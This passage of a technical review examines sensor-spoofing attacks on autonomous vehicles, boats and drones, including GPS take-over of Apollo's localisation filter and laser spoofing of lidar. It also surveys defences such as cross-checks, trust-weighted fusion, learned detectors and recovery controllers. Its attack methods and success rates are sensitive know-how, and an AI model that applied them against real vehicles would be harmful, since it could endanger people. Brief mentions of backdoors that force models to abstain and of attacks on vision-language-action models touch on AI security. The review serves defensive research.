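Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, looked for this weakness in the localisation filter of Baidu's Apollo. The filter receives a satellite position once a second, a lidar position (from matching scans to a stored map) five times a second, and inertial readings 200 times a second. Its outlier test works much like the gate above. The filter was a strong target because its reported error on real roads was only 5.4 centimetres.

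The researchers first searched for the most harmful false satellite positions in each ten-second window of a recorded drive in California. In 76% of the windows, these moved the estimate of the car's position by less than 0.9 metres, about enough to put a car off a local road. The outlier test kept the first shift to a few centimetres, and the lidar then corrected it five times before the next satellite reading. On an artificial drive without sensor noise, the estimate never moved by more than 7.6 centimetres.

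In 14% of the real windows, however, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. The estimate had moved so far towards the false positions that the lidar's correct positions looked like outliers, and the filter rejected them. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. The effect was most strongly associated with high uncertainty in the filter's own state and in the lidar position. Both make the filter rely more on the satellite signal, as the less accurate odometry did for the drone. Ordinary sensor noise and map-matching errors created the opportunity, so the attacker did not need a second attack.

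An attacker can't see the filter's uncertainty directly, but can see its effect on the car's movement. The researchers' attack, FusionRipper, uses a spoofer in a following car, which keeps the false offset small until the victim visibly drifts, then increases it. They tested the attack on six recorded drives, starting at every possible point. Given two minutes, it put the estimated position off the road at least 97% of the time and far enough over for the wrong-way attack at least 91.3% of the time. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average. The timing mattered, because random false offsets on the California drive achieved the off-road goal only 3.7% of the time.

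These success rates use the attack settings that worked best on each drive, which a real attacker wouldn't know in advance. When the researchers chose the settings on four drives and tried them on a fifth, the averages were 84.2% and 80.7%.

The filter software and the sensor recordings were real, but the researchers inserted the false positions as numbers instead of transmitting a radio signal. Only the California recording came with the map that the lidar software needed, so for the other five drives they assumed perfectly accurate lidar positions, which made the attack harder. They then added Apollo's steering response to the California recording, and the success rates were still 97.0% and 93.9%. In a simulator running the complete driving system, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a traffic sign in another. The researchers didn't attack a real car or test whether a following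 car could track its victim accurately enough. Apollo's filter was the only production-grade one available to them, so it's unclear how vulnerable other companies' cars were.

FusionRipper has to wait until the filter is highly uncertain, but a second attack on the lidar might create that uncertainty. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) studies lidar spoofing that disrupts localisation, but assumes a robot that navigates by lidar alone, without satellite or inertial readings. Each study therefore covers only half of the combined attack. It has not been shown whether a lidar spoofer could make the filter uncertain enough without triggering an alarm.

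### Lasers aimed at a moving car

Earlier physical tests of lidar spoofing used stationary targets or vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h, with the attacker at most 15 metres away, so there was good reason to doubt that the attack would work outside a laboratory. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a roadside device that tracks the lidar on an approaching car and aims laser pulses at it. In tests with real lasers, real lidars and a real car, the device could aim at the car from 110 metres away while it was driving at 60 km/h.

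The false pulses overwrite the lidar's own echoes, so real objects disappear from the scan. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance at 60 km/h. At that speed, a car covers the preceding 90 metres in about 5.4 seconds, which is long enough for it to pass the point where it could still stop in time. The device could also add more than 1,000 false points to a scan at the same speed.

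Some newer lidars have a defence called pulse fingerprinting. The manufacturers don't publish the details, but the lidar probably sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap and accepts only echoes with the matching gap. An earlier attack got past this check 2.1% of the time. The new version sends pulses fast enough that some match the gap by chance, and it removed more than 96% of the points within a limited field of view on three commercial lidars. When the car was driving at 60 km/h, the attack succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away. More elaborate fingerprints would help, but they need more laser power, which could shorten the lidar's range or endanger people's eyes.

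Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle failed to detect an object the size of an SUV and crashed into a mock-up of a parked car. For safety, they ran this removal test at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road. They did not demonstrate a crash at 60 km/h, but it is a reasonable inference from this test and the faster ones, which showed that the lasers work at driving speed. They also assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height.

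### Camera and lidar together

A camera might still detect the car that has disappeared from the lidar scan. Whether this helps depends on how the software resolves the disagreement. If it reports an object when either sensor detects one, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide a car but only one to create a phantom. If it requires both sensors to agree, fooling one is enough to hide a car. With two equally reliable sensors, no fixed rule prevents both hidden cars and phantoms when one sensor may be false. A two-out-of-three vote prevents both when one sensor is false, which is consistent with the requirement that fewer than half the sensors be false.

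Many driving systems rely more on lidar than on other sensors because it measures distance directly. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues trace how removing an object from the lidar scan can lead to a collision. Sensor fusion doesn't prevent this if it relies mainly on lidar, though the attack has to be nearly continuous and the hidden object has to be close. Relying on lidar also leaves fusion vulnerable to two other attacks, one that delays lidar detection and one that distorts the vehicle's estimate of its own movement.

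Requiring stricter agreement between the sensors would stop the single-sensor phantom, but not the coordinated one simulated in *Cross-Modal Phantom*. Sato's device makes the lidar half of such an attack more believable, but an attacker would still have to line up the two halves on a moving car.

Another vehicle's sensors may provide a more independent check. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, compare a car's lidar scan with those of its neighbours to identify phantom objects and estimate where the real obstacles are. Their controller then guarantees that the car avoids the estimated locations. The method assumes an attacker can spoof only one vehicle at a time, which is plausible for lidar because the laser beam is narrow and has to follow its target. The assumption is much less plausible for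 satellite spoofing, because a radio signal can reach every car on the street. If the cars use satellite positions to line up their scans, one spoofer could disrupt the comparison without attacking any lidar.

### Checking one sensor against another at sea

In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025), Walter, Barrett and Tam tested cross-checking on data from an uncrewed boat near Plymouth, England. The boat had a camera, radar and a receiver for AIS, the radio system ships use to report their identity, position and size. AIS messages are easy to fake. A separate neural network for each source detected vessels and gave each detection, or contact, a confidence between 0 and 1.

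The system then applies three checks to every contact:

- Do the other sensors detect something that matches it?
- Is its position consistent with theirs?
- Does its size fit? A radar echo from a buoy shouldn't accompany an AIS message from an oil tanker.

Each check adds a fixed amount to the confidence if the contact passes and subtracts the same amount if it fails. The final score is

$$C = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ C_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\delta_k s_k\right)\right)$$

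where $C_0$ is the network's original confidence, $\delta_k$ is the amount for check $k$, and $s_k$ is $+1$ for a pass and $-1$ for a failure. If each amount is 0.3, a phantom ship with an original confidence of 0.5 falls to zero after failing two checks. The system doesn't delete the contact. It passes the score to a remote operator or to other software.

According to the paper's abstract, the checks reduced the loss by up to 35% for perturbation attacks on several sources and by up to 100% for adversarial patches and spoofing. The loss is the average squared difference between the final confidence and the true value, which is 0 for a phantom. The table also lists the average absolute error from the same experiments, a measure that gives less weight to large errors.

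| Attack | Squared loss without checks | Squared loss with checks | Reduction in squared loss | Reduction in absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations that create AIS and radar contacts | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% | 23% |
| Patch that fools the camera | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% | 100% |
| One false AIS or radar signal | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% | 100% |
| Three false signals | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% | 13% |
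| Five false signals | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% | 18% |

The 100% for spoofing applies only to a single false signal, and most of the benefit disappeared with three. Walter and colleagues suggest that more false signals give the system more information to check, but this explains only the small improvement from three signals to five. The large drop more likely happened because false contacts can confirm one another, for example when a false radar echo happens to be near a false AIS position. The perfect scores also depend partly on the cut-off at zero, because an isolated phantom can fail every check and its score then can't go any lower.

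The system displays AIS, radar and camera data in one picture and passes it to all three networks, which gives the separate sensors a common point of failure. By altering this picture, the perturbation attack created false AIS and radar contacts together. JPEG compression, a standard way to remove small alterations from an image, reduced the squared loss by 61%, considerably more than the new checks did. However, Walter and colleagues note that its results were less consistent, that it can erase small, distant vessels, and that attackers can design images to survive it. They suggest combining compression with the new checks.

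Cross-checking can also lower confidence in a real object. A kayak has no AIS transmitter and may give only a weak radar echo, so it could fail the same checks as a phantom. In 300 scenes without an attack, the checks reduced the average squared loss from 0.171 to 0.121, so most real contacts benefited. But the spread of the errors implies that at least one real contact ended with confidence below 0.23, under the networks' normal detection threshold of 0.3. That one contact could matter more for avoiding collisions than the improvement in the average.

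The researchers held demonstrations at sea, but the figures come from recorded screens with the attacks added. They designed the perturbations and patches to fool the neural networks, not the checks that followed, so the experiments don't measure resistance to an adaptive attacker. The checks also increased the average processing time from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds, which is probably acceptable on a slow boat but harder to accommodate on a fast drone.

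### Weighting sensors by trust

Adding or subtracting fixed amounts is a crude way to express distrust. Trust-weighted fusion builds it into the weights, so that a suspect sensor still contributes but counts for less:

$$w_i = \frac{t_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j t_j/\sigma_j^2}$$

The trust score $t_i$ ranges from 0, for a sensor the filter ignores, to 1, for a sensor with no evidence against it. In the drone example, reducing the satellite receiver's trust score to 0.1 lowers its weight from 0.9 to 0.47. The largest false offset that passes the original gate then moves the estimate by 4.5 metres instead of 8.5.

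If the suspicion is mistaken and the satellite signal is genuine, the new weights raise the estimate's standard deviation from 0.95 to 1.65 metres. Discarding the satellite position would raise it to 3 metres, the standard deviation of odometry alone. Trust weights therefore allow more graceful degradation than a gate, which either accepts or rejects a reading.

But the attacker may be able to influence the trust scores too. If a disturbance lowers the odometry's trust to 0.1, the satellite position's weight rises to 0.99 and the same false offset moves the estimate by 9.4 metres. Scores based on agreement between sensors are particularly risky, because two sensors with the same false reading will raise each other's scores and lower the score of an accurate one. Trust scores need to be based on other evidence, such as a physical property of the signal.

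*C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes a way to detect counterfeit GPS signals by turning the receiver's antenna. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so turning the antenna changes the strength of their signals by different amounts. Counterfeit signals from a single transmitter don't follow this pattern. The method needs only measurements that ordinary receivers already provide. An attacker with several well-placed transmitters might imitate the pattern, but this would take considerably more effort.

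### Checking the timing

Sensors should also agree on when something happened. A spoofer has to observe the drone's real movements before matching them, so the false signal lags behind. If the drone brakes at 3 m/s² and the false signal reflects this half a second late, the speed reported by satellite navigation is 1.5 m/s higher than the accelerometers imply while the drone brakes. That difference could be obvious even if the position is within the gate. It disappears at constant speed, so this check works best while the drone is manoeuvring. A drone could make small, unpredictable changes of speed to test a suspect signal.

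Combined attacks can defeat this check in two ways. Malware on the drone could send the drone's commands to the spoofer before the drone moves, which removes the delay. Sound aimed at the accelerometers could make their readings too poor for a useful comparison.

A drone can also compare satellite time with its own clock. In meaconing, an attacker rebroadcasts real satellite signals after a delay, so the time calculated from them falls behind. A drone with an independent clock might detect a sudden change. But if the receiver constantly resets that clock to satellite time, the clock will continue to agree with the false signal.

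The result against pulse fingerprinting, a timing check within a single sensor, also applies to other timing checks. They all have to tolerate small errors, so an attacker who can make enough attempts may eventually land within the tolerance. Designers should consider how many attempts a check allows as well as how likely each one is to pass.

### Detecting spoofing in flight records

A learned detector can look for patterns across many readings that a gate that checks one reading at a time would miss. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes a study led by Iyanuoluwa Alegbeleye at East Texas A&M University. The study used a public dataset of 96 real drone flights, 54 of them under controlled spoofing attacks. Some attacks reported a fixed false location, and others reported one that changed over time.

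The researchers set aside 22 whole flights for testing. Random short stretches would have made a weaker test, because neighbouring stretches of one flight are so similar that a model could do well by memorising the flight. They compared eight models that used the drone's speed, direction and timing but no satellite data. The best models had been pretrained on large collections of time-series data. One of these, Chronos, scored 97.5% with only ten consecutive readings, on a measure that combines the share of abnormal stretches caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

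A detector that scores 97.5% could still raise many false alarms in daily use. Suppose it catches 97.5% of spoofed stretches of data and raises a false alarm on 2.5% of normal ones, which would give about this score if half the test data were abnormal. A drone that checks once a second would have around 45 false alarms in a normal half-hour flight. If only one stretch in 1,000 were spoofed, about 26 of every 27 alarms would be false. Waiting for several alarms in a row would help, but false alarms may come in clusters, for example in gusty wind, and waiting gives the spoofer more time.

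The detector also depends on the attack noticeably changing the drone's motion. A sudden false location makes the drone turn or accelerate to correct an error that doesn't exist. A slow drift may cause only small corrections that look ordinary, like the simulated attacks that left alarm rates unchanged. The study didn't cover a spoofer who knows how the detector works or who also disturbs the motion sensors. Leaving out the satellite data makes the detector depend less on the receiver but more on those sensors.

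The researchers' next step is to run the detector in flight. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists the difficulty of validating classifiers in real flight among the main obstacles to learned spoofing detection, along with limited onboard computing and a shortage of data covering different kinds of attack. *A real time lightweight onboard security framework for UAVs* uses recorded velocities in a similar way and reports 10 flight trials. Even if a detector succeeded in all ten such trials, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

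### When another sensor helps

The formula for the largest shift shows how much a new sensor helps. Suppose the drone in the first example gets a lidar that finds its position from a map, with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1 metre. The combined standard deviation of the sensors other than the satellite receiver falls from 3 metres to 0.95, and the largest shift that a satellite spoofer can cause falls from 8.5 metres to 2.0. If the lidar had a standard deviation of 10 metres, the shift would fall only to 8.1 metres. So to reduce the shift substantially, a new sensor has to be accurate as well as independent, and has to stay accurate during the attack. If the attacker also blinds the lidar and the filter adjusts its weights accordingly, the largest shift returns to 8.5 metres.

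If the lidar is replaced with an equally accurate inertial system that regularly corrects itself from the satellite receiver, a spoofer can shift both positions by 20 metres by moving the satellite position slowly enough for the inertial system to follow. The two sources then agree, and each differs by only 2 metres from the weighted average of the other two sensors, well within its 4.1-metre gate. The odometry differs from them by 20 metres, beyond its 9.2-metre gate, so the filter rejects the only correct sensor. With two sensors, the gate limited the shift to 8.5 metres. Adding the third removes that limit because the filter treats two readings affected by the same false signal as independent.

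The same paper on antenna orientation reports that in recent incidents, spoofed signals misled aircraft flight management systems. The signals also corrupted the inertial reference systems that should have served as a backup, because these take periodic updates from GPS. An inertial system that ignored GPS would slowly drift, but the spoofer couldn't control the direction of the drift.

For cars, Shen and colleagues recommend checking the fused position against a camera that detects lane markings, since a car that leaves the road should also leave its lane. The camera doesn't depend on satellite signals or the lidar's map, so the check is fairly independent. The check is imperfect because lane markings wear away, cars change lanes for legitimate reasons, and researchers have already fooled lane detectors with physical attacks. Still, an attacker would need a second, quite different attack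 to defeat it. Even a perfect alarm wouldn't give the car its correct position, so the car would still need a safe way to stop.

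## Experiments with detection, fallback and recovery on vehicles and drones

After an alarm, a vehicle still has to identify which sensors are giving false readings, work out where it is without them and stay under control. A group led from the University of British Columbia has built three systems that attempt this and tested them on simulated and real vehicles.

### Three seconds for the whole sequence

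Recovery from a sensor attack has six steps:

1. The vehicle detects that its readings no longer fit its motion.
2. It identifies the attacked sensors.
3. It reconstructs its state without them, using the remaining sensors and a model of how it moves.
4. It switches to a controller that can work with this poorer estimate.
5. It continues the mission or stops.
6. It returns to normal operation when the attack ends.

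The first four steps, and the correction that follows, have to finish before the vehicle runs out of room. If the attack pushes it sideways at speed $v$ and it has a margin $d$, then

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{identify}} + t_{\text{reconstruct}} + t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{correct}} \;\le\; \frac{d}{v}$$

A car that drifts sideways at 0.3 m/s with 0.9 metres to spare uses up that margin in 3 seconds. If detection takes 1.5 seconds and the next three steps take half a second together, the car has 1 second left to stop the drift. A more cautious detector that waited 2.5 seconds would leave no time for the correction.

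Detection can take longer than that. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, measured how long small, persistent false readings could go unnoticed by a good detector. When the attack falsified every sensor, the detector caught it within 3.3 seconds. When it falsified only the satellite position, detection took up to 15 to 18 seconds. In 15 seconds the car would drift 4.5 metres, more than the width of a lane. It would stay within its margin only if the drift were slower than 0.06 m/s. A detector that is too slow for a car may still be fast enough for a drone in open sky, which may have several metres to spare.

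### Simplex, and why both controllers can be wrong

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, is a standard design for the switching step. A complex, high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the vehicle, with a simple, trusted controller on standby. A runtime monitor checks the vehicle's state and switches to the simple controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the vehicle safe.

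Suppose a drone flies towards a fence at speed $v$, and can accelerate or brake at $a$. The monitor checks the distance every $\Delta$ seconds. Before the next check, the untrusted controller might accelerate towards the fence, so the monitor has to switch once the distance falls to

$$v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a\Delta^2 + \frac{(v + a\Delta)^2}{2a}$$

The first two terms are the distance the drone could cover before the next check, and the last is its braking distance from the speed it would then have. With $v = 6$ m/s, $a = 3$ m/s² and $\Delta = 0.1$ seconds, the monitor switches 7.2 metres from the fence, so the drone won't hit it whatever the untrusted controller does.

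But this works only if the estimated distance to the fence is right. If a spoofer makes the fence seem 5 metres further away than it is, the monitor doesn't switch to the trusted controller until the drone is 2.2 metres away. The trusted controller brakes as hard as it can, but the drone still hits the fence at about 4.8 m/s. Both controllers and the monitor work as designed. The trusted controller guards against errors in the other controller, but it can't correct a false position that all three components use.

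If the position error can't exceed 5 metres, the monitor can switch at 12.2 metres instead, but it will switch more often. A rangefinder pointing at the fence would be better, because a satellite spoofer can't affect it. Al-Eryani's result on false channels, described earlier, sets the limit for monitors that have neither.

The group's first and third systems reverse the Simplex design by using a simple controller in normal operation and a trained neural network as the fallback. *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bulusu, 2025) lists learned control without stability guarantees as one of four main gaps in the field. The case for trusting these fallbacks therefore depends on how they performed in tests.

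### PID-Piper: a learned controller in parallel

Most drones use a PID controller, which responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. It corrects well for wind but can make an attack worse. In one test, false satellite readings caused position errors of at most 0.2 metres, and the controller rolled the drone between −10 and 20 degrees in response.

In *PID-Piper*, Dash, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict the commands the PID controller would give without an attack. They removed the inputs that fluctuate most under attack, which left 24 of 44. The network also uses recent inputs and gives less weight to one that suddenly changes. The PID controller and the network both run all the time, and a CUSUM detector keeps a running total of the difference between their commands. When the total passes a threshold, the network takes over, and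 the PID controller resumes control once their commands are nearly the same again. In a test flight under attack, the PID controller's roll commands were wrong by 8.1 degrees on average and the network's by 0.9.

The researchers tested three simulated vehicles, two real drones and a real rover with large false readings from either the gyroscope or the satellite receiver. About 83% of missions ended within 10 metres of the destination, compared with 13% for an earlier recovery method, and no vehicle crashed or stalled. There were no false alarms, and the extra processor load was about 7%.

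PID-Piper does not identify which sensor is under attack, so its network keeps using that sensor's readings. This can work if the other inputs are correct, but Pattabiraman (2022), one of its designers, acknowledged that it could not handle simultaneous attacks on several sensors, such as the satellite receiver and the gyroscope.

### DeLorean: find the false sensors first

DeLorean, the system in the 2022 paper, adds the missing step. It works as follows:

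1. During normal operation, it stores the vehicle's estimated states in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds and keeps the previous window.
2. After an alarm from PID-Piper's detector, it checks how fast each part of the state is changing. If two successive changes are larger than in attack-free missions, it blames the sensor that measures that part.
3. It discards the current window, takes the last trusted state from the previous one, and uses a model of the vehicle to calculate forward to the present. It does this only for the blamed sensors and keeps the live readings from the others.
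4. A recovery controller steers the vehicle until the alarm ends.

The next table shows results for two simulated vehicles, a quadcopter and a rover. Each cell gives the share of missions that crashed, then the share that succeeded. Worst-case recovery uses the same kind of controller as DeLorean but ignores every sensor as soon as there is an alarm.

| Sensor types attacked at once | PID-Piper | Worst-case recovery | DeLorean |
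|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% / 100% | 0% / 90% | 0% / 100% |
| 2 | 64% / 20% | 0% / 84% | 0% / 100% |
| 3 | 100% / 0% | 0% / 84% | 0% / 100% |
| 4 | 100% / 0% | 4% / 82% | 4% / 88% |
| 5 | 100% / 0% | 4% / 82% | 4% / 82% |

PID-Piper performed far worse when two sensors were attacked instead of one, which shows that testing single attacks can reveal little about combined ones. Worst-case recovery doesn't have this weakness, but it discards good sensor data. When Dash and colleagues attacked two of a real drone's five sensor types during take-off, the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 under worst-case recovery, and after a second attack it landed 15 metres from its destination. On a similar flight, DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its planned path during the first attack and landed it at the destination. In simulations with one sensor type attacked, worst-case recovery lengthened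 missions by 14.5% and DeLorean by 2.4%.

On three real drones and a real rover, every mission succeeded with up to three sensor types attacked. With all five attacked, 80% succeeded and no vehicle crashed, which is surprisingly good for vehicles that had no trustworthy sensors and only a model to go by. One reason is that the attacks were short. The researchers assumed that an attacker could reach the vehicle only within a 200-metre zone, and the attacks in their drone example lasted 20 to 30 seconds. With a constant error in acceleration, an attack that lasted twice as long would leave the vehicle about four times as far off.

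The attacks also changed the sensor readings in software, even on the real vehicles, as did those in the tests of PID-Piper and SpecGuard. These tests show how real motors and airframes respond to false data, but not whether an attacker could deliver several false signals to a moving drone at once.

DeLorean added 5.5% to 9.2% to the processor load. It raised battery use by 14% to 22%, because recovery made the motors work harder and for longer. A flight expected to use 80% of a drone's battery could need almost 98%.

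### A history that may already be false

DeLorean depends on the previous window containing no data corrupted by the attack. Its designers made each window slightly longer than the longest time an attack had escaped detection, but an attack can still begin in one window and be detected in the next. Suppose the windows last 15.5 seconds, starting at launch, and an attack begins at second 10. If the detector flags it at second 25, DeLorean discards the second window and falls back on the first, whose last 5.5 seconds of data are also corrupted.

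Dash and colleagues tested three attacks by someone who knew the design. An attack with random errors failed to corrupt the history. One that grew gradually from second 10 went undetected in the first window and moved the simulated drone 3.3 metres off course before it was detected at second 25. An intermittent attack moved the drone 2.1 metres. The drone recovered from all three because the corruption was small. An attacker who also delayed detection by raising the vehicle's ordinary noise might corrupt more of the history, but the experiments didn't include that combination.

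Starting from an older state would be safer in this respect, but the model would have to calculate further forward, so its errors would have longer to grow.

### SpecGuard: recover without breaking the rules

A drone that avoids an immediate crash can still fly into a building a few seconds later. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) argue that earlier methods focused on preventing an immediate crash and ignored mission rules such as altitude limits, no-fly boundaries and minimum distances from obstacles.

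They wrote 12 such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on changing quantities. Some rules must always hold, such as staying more than 5 metres from obstacles. Others must become true within a set period, such as reaching a waypoint. They then trained a policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward that falls as the vehicle gets close to breaking a rule. For a vehicle that must stay within $a$ metres of its route and is now $f$ metres from it, the reward is

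$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,k(f-a)}}$$

and zero beyond the limit. With $a = 10$ and $k = 1$, the reward is 0.88 at 8 metres and 0.62 at 9.5, so the policy learns to turn back before it reaches the boundary. A simpler reward, 1 for obeying a rule and 0 for breaking it, led to about 25% rule violations even without an attack. The graded reward led to none in 500 missions for each version of the policy.

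The second stage of training added an opponent that learned when and how strongly to attack. Spoofed satellite signals can add up to 50 metres of error, which is too wide a range to cover in training, so SpecGuard first uses DeLorean's method to reconstruct the state. The policy then only has to handle the error that remains. Violations rose from 13.5% to 60.4% without the trained policy, and to 67.9% without the reconstruction.

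The researchers ran more than 18,000 simulated missions across the whole study, mostly attacking one sensor at a time. SpecGuard completed 92.1% of missions under large false readings and 90.4% under stealthy ones, with no collisions. It also completed 18 of 20 missions on a real drone and all 20 on a real rover. It raised the processor load by between 13.7% and 15.3%, about twice as much as DeLorean did.

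The one combined attack tested, on the satellite receiver and gyroscope together, raised rule violations to 24% in 600 simulated missions. The collapse in PID-Piper's performance looks far worse, but the two tests measured different things, so they don't show which method copes better when two sensors give false readings.

### Why the success rates don't match

| | PID-Piper | DeLorean | SpecGuard |
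|---|---|---|---|
| Real vehicles | 2 drones, 1 rover | 3 drones, 1 rover | 1 drone, 1 rover |
| Sensor types attacked at once | 1 | 1 to 5 | 1, and 2 in one test |
| Missions completed in its own tests | 83% | 80–100% | 90–100% |
| Crashes | None | 0–4% simulated, none real | None |
| False alarms | None | Needless recovery in 5% of windy missions | Not measured |
| Extra processor load | About 7% | 5.5–9.2% | 13.7–15.3% |

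These figures come from different tests, and a system's results can vary widely between papers. PID-Piper completed 83% of missions in its own paper, 100% of single-sensor missions in the DeLorean paper, and at most 46% of missions in the SpecGuard paper. DeLorean completed every single-sensor mission in its own paper but only about 46% of missions in the SpecGuard paper, where about 44% of its missions ended in a collision (81% of its failures).

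SpecGuard's tests were harder than DeLorean's. They allowed an error of 5 metres at the destination instead of 10, and they included cities and other places with obstacles, which the DeLorean tests had left out. The version of DeLorean used in the comparison may also have been weaker than the original. The SpecGuard paper describes it as relying on the vehicle's original controller, whereas the 2022 experiments used a special recovery controller. When Dash and colleagues combined DeLorean's reconstruction with the vehicle's original controller in a separate test, the combination completed 45.8% of missions, almost the same score as they report for DeLorean. The comparison therefore shows that reconstruction alone is not enough where there are obstacles, but it may understate how well the original DeLorean would perform.

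### Recovery from altered software

All three systems assume that the attacker can't alter the vehicle's software, and PID-Piper and SpecGuard also assume clean training. Tsai and Hariri, in *Intelligent Obstacle Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles Under Security Threats*, studied an intruder who does alter it, changing the settings of a car's object detector so that it ignores stop signs. The car's computer regularly calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the detector's model and settings, and switches to a backup copy if the fingerprint has changed.

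On a one-tenth-scale car, the defence raised mission success from zero to over 90%, with five trials for each condition. It became less reliable as the car went faster. At 1.75 m/s, equivalent to 63 km/h for a full-sized car, the car avoided the pedestrian in only one test. A faster car reaches the pedestrian sooner, so the same delay in detecting the change leaves less time to respond.

Wind and sensor noise can't change the fingerprint, so they can't cause false alarms. But the backup uses the same cameras and can't help if the images are false. A vehicle could carry both kinds of defence. An attacker might then alter the recovery software before spoofing the sensors, a sequence that none of these experiments tested.

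Two newer methods described earlier change individual steps of the sequence. The 2025 safety filter can skip identifying the false sensor, and RobResilience, from September 2026, focuses on deciding whether to continue or stop.

### The cost of caution

An operator should stop a vehicle if the expected cost of going on exceeds the cost of stopping. If $p$ is the probability that a crash will follow and stopping would prevent it, the rule is to stop when

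$$p > \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{crash}}}$$

If a crash is 100 times as bad as a stop, the vehicle should stop as soon as $p$ passes 1%. This rule is sensible for accidental faults, but it lets an attacker stop the vehicle by raising $p$ just above 1%. A spoofer beside a busy road could do this to every car that passes. The stopped cars would also block the road, so each stop would do more harm than the 100-to-1 ratio implies. Backdoors that force a model to abstain exploit the same weakness.

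Ordinary conditions can also cause false alarms. In simulations with a 15 km/h wind and 20 missions per method, three detectors raised false alarms in 15% to 20% of missions. One was PID-Piper's, which had raised none in its original evaluation. DeLorean started an unnecessary recovery in only 5% of missions, because its diagnosis checks the sensors separately after an alarm. That was one mission in 20, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 25%. A change of payload may cause false alarms too. Bulusu points out that it alters how a drone responds to commands, so a model learned while the drone carries a package may be wrong after delivery.

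The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. In the windy missions, DeLorean's needless recoveries caused delays of only about 1%. If 5% of flights had a false alarm, a fleet making 1,000 flights a day would have about 50 slightly late deliveries with this response, or about 50 unplanned landings if each alarm made the drone land immediately.

The safest way to stop also depends on the vehicle:

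- A car can brake within seconds, but a stationary car in a fast lane or a tunnel is a hazard. Pulling over is safer, but the car needs to know where the edge of the road is.
- A large ship may travel a kilometre or more before it stops. Wind and current then move it, so in a narrow channel it may be safer to keep steering at low speed.
- A quadcopter can hover, but only until its battery runs low, and it drifts if its position estimate is false. Landing may put it on a road, in water or, as Dash and colleagues warn, in the attacker's hands. A drone with fixed wings can't hover at all.

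### Graded modes instead of a single stop

A vehicle with several modes of operation can respond to weak evidence without stopping. The medicine drone might have these:

| Mode | Reason for entering it | What the drone gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No significant evidence of an attack | Nothing |
| Cautious | Sensors disagree slightly | Speed, and routes close to obstacles |
| Reduced sensors | One sensor is probably false | Deliveries to small landing pads |
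| Return | Too few independent sensors for a safe delivery | The delivery |
| Immediate landing | The fallback can't keep the drone within safe limits | The delivery, and perhaps the drone |

Milder responses can start on weaker evidence. Suppose the cautious mode does a tenth as much harm as a stop and prevents half the crashes. If a crash still does as much harm as 100 stops, the cautious mode is worth using once $p$ passes 0.2%, and the drone can wait for stronger evidence before stopping.

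Slowing down gives a car more time to respond to some attacks but not others. If an attack causes a heading error of 1.15 degrees, a car travelling at 15 m/s drifts sideways at 0.3 m/s. Halving its speed halves the drift rate and extends the time available from 3 seconds to 6. But if the false satellite position moves sideways at 0.3 m/s, the steering will follow it at almost any normal speed, and the car gains time only by relying less on the satellite position. The fallback mode therefore has to suit the kind of attack as well as its severity.

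Returning to normal operation should require stricter conditions than leaving it. PID-Piper hands back control once its two controllers agree, so an attacker could pause until then and start again. Requiring the controllers to agree for longer would limit the number of switches, but would also let a brief attack slow the vehicle for longer. An attacker who knows the thresholds could keep the drone in the cautious mode indefinitely. If that mode reduces the day's deliveries by a quarter, the attacker can reliably cause that loss, but needs much stronger false evidence to stop the remaining deliveries.

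The experiments on these three systems didn't test a full set of graded modes against an adaptive attacker. SpecGuard comes closest to having such a set, because its policy can break a minor rule to keep a vital one. Under attack, it broke some rules but never those on collisions, the operating boundary or the no-fly boundary. Its opponent learned during training, but the attacks in the final tests added constant, rising or falling errors that don't seem to have been optimised against the finished policy. The three adaptive attacks on DeLorean were meant to corrupt its history, not to provoke needless recoveries. A proper test would let the attacker choose between causing a crash and wasting the vehicle's time, and would report both crashes and lost time.

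## Tests of robots and vehicles controlled by vision-language models

The vehicles in the recovery experiments had separate software for perception, planning and control. Newer designs use one large neural network, trained on pictures and text, for much of this work. One type, the vision-language model, takes images and written instructions and returns text. For example, it might be given a drone's photograph of two rooftops and the question of which is safer to land on. If it returns "left", an ordinary flight controller flies the drone there. A vision-language-action model also replaces much of the controller, because it outputs movements directly, such as the next few changes in the position of a robot's gripper.

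*AttackVLA* (2025) divides a vision-language-action model into three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a language model processes these together with the instruction, and an action tokenizer links the language model's output to movements. Some newer models generate smooth movements with a separate network instead of the tokenizer. In a vision-language model, the answer is

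$$y = f_l\bigl(f_v(I),\; f_t(p)\bigr)$$

where $I$ is the image and $p$ is the operator's written prompt. The functions $f_v$ and $f_t$ convert both into the same kind of numbers, and the language model $f_l$ combines them.

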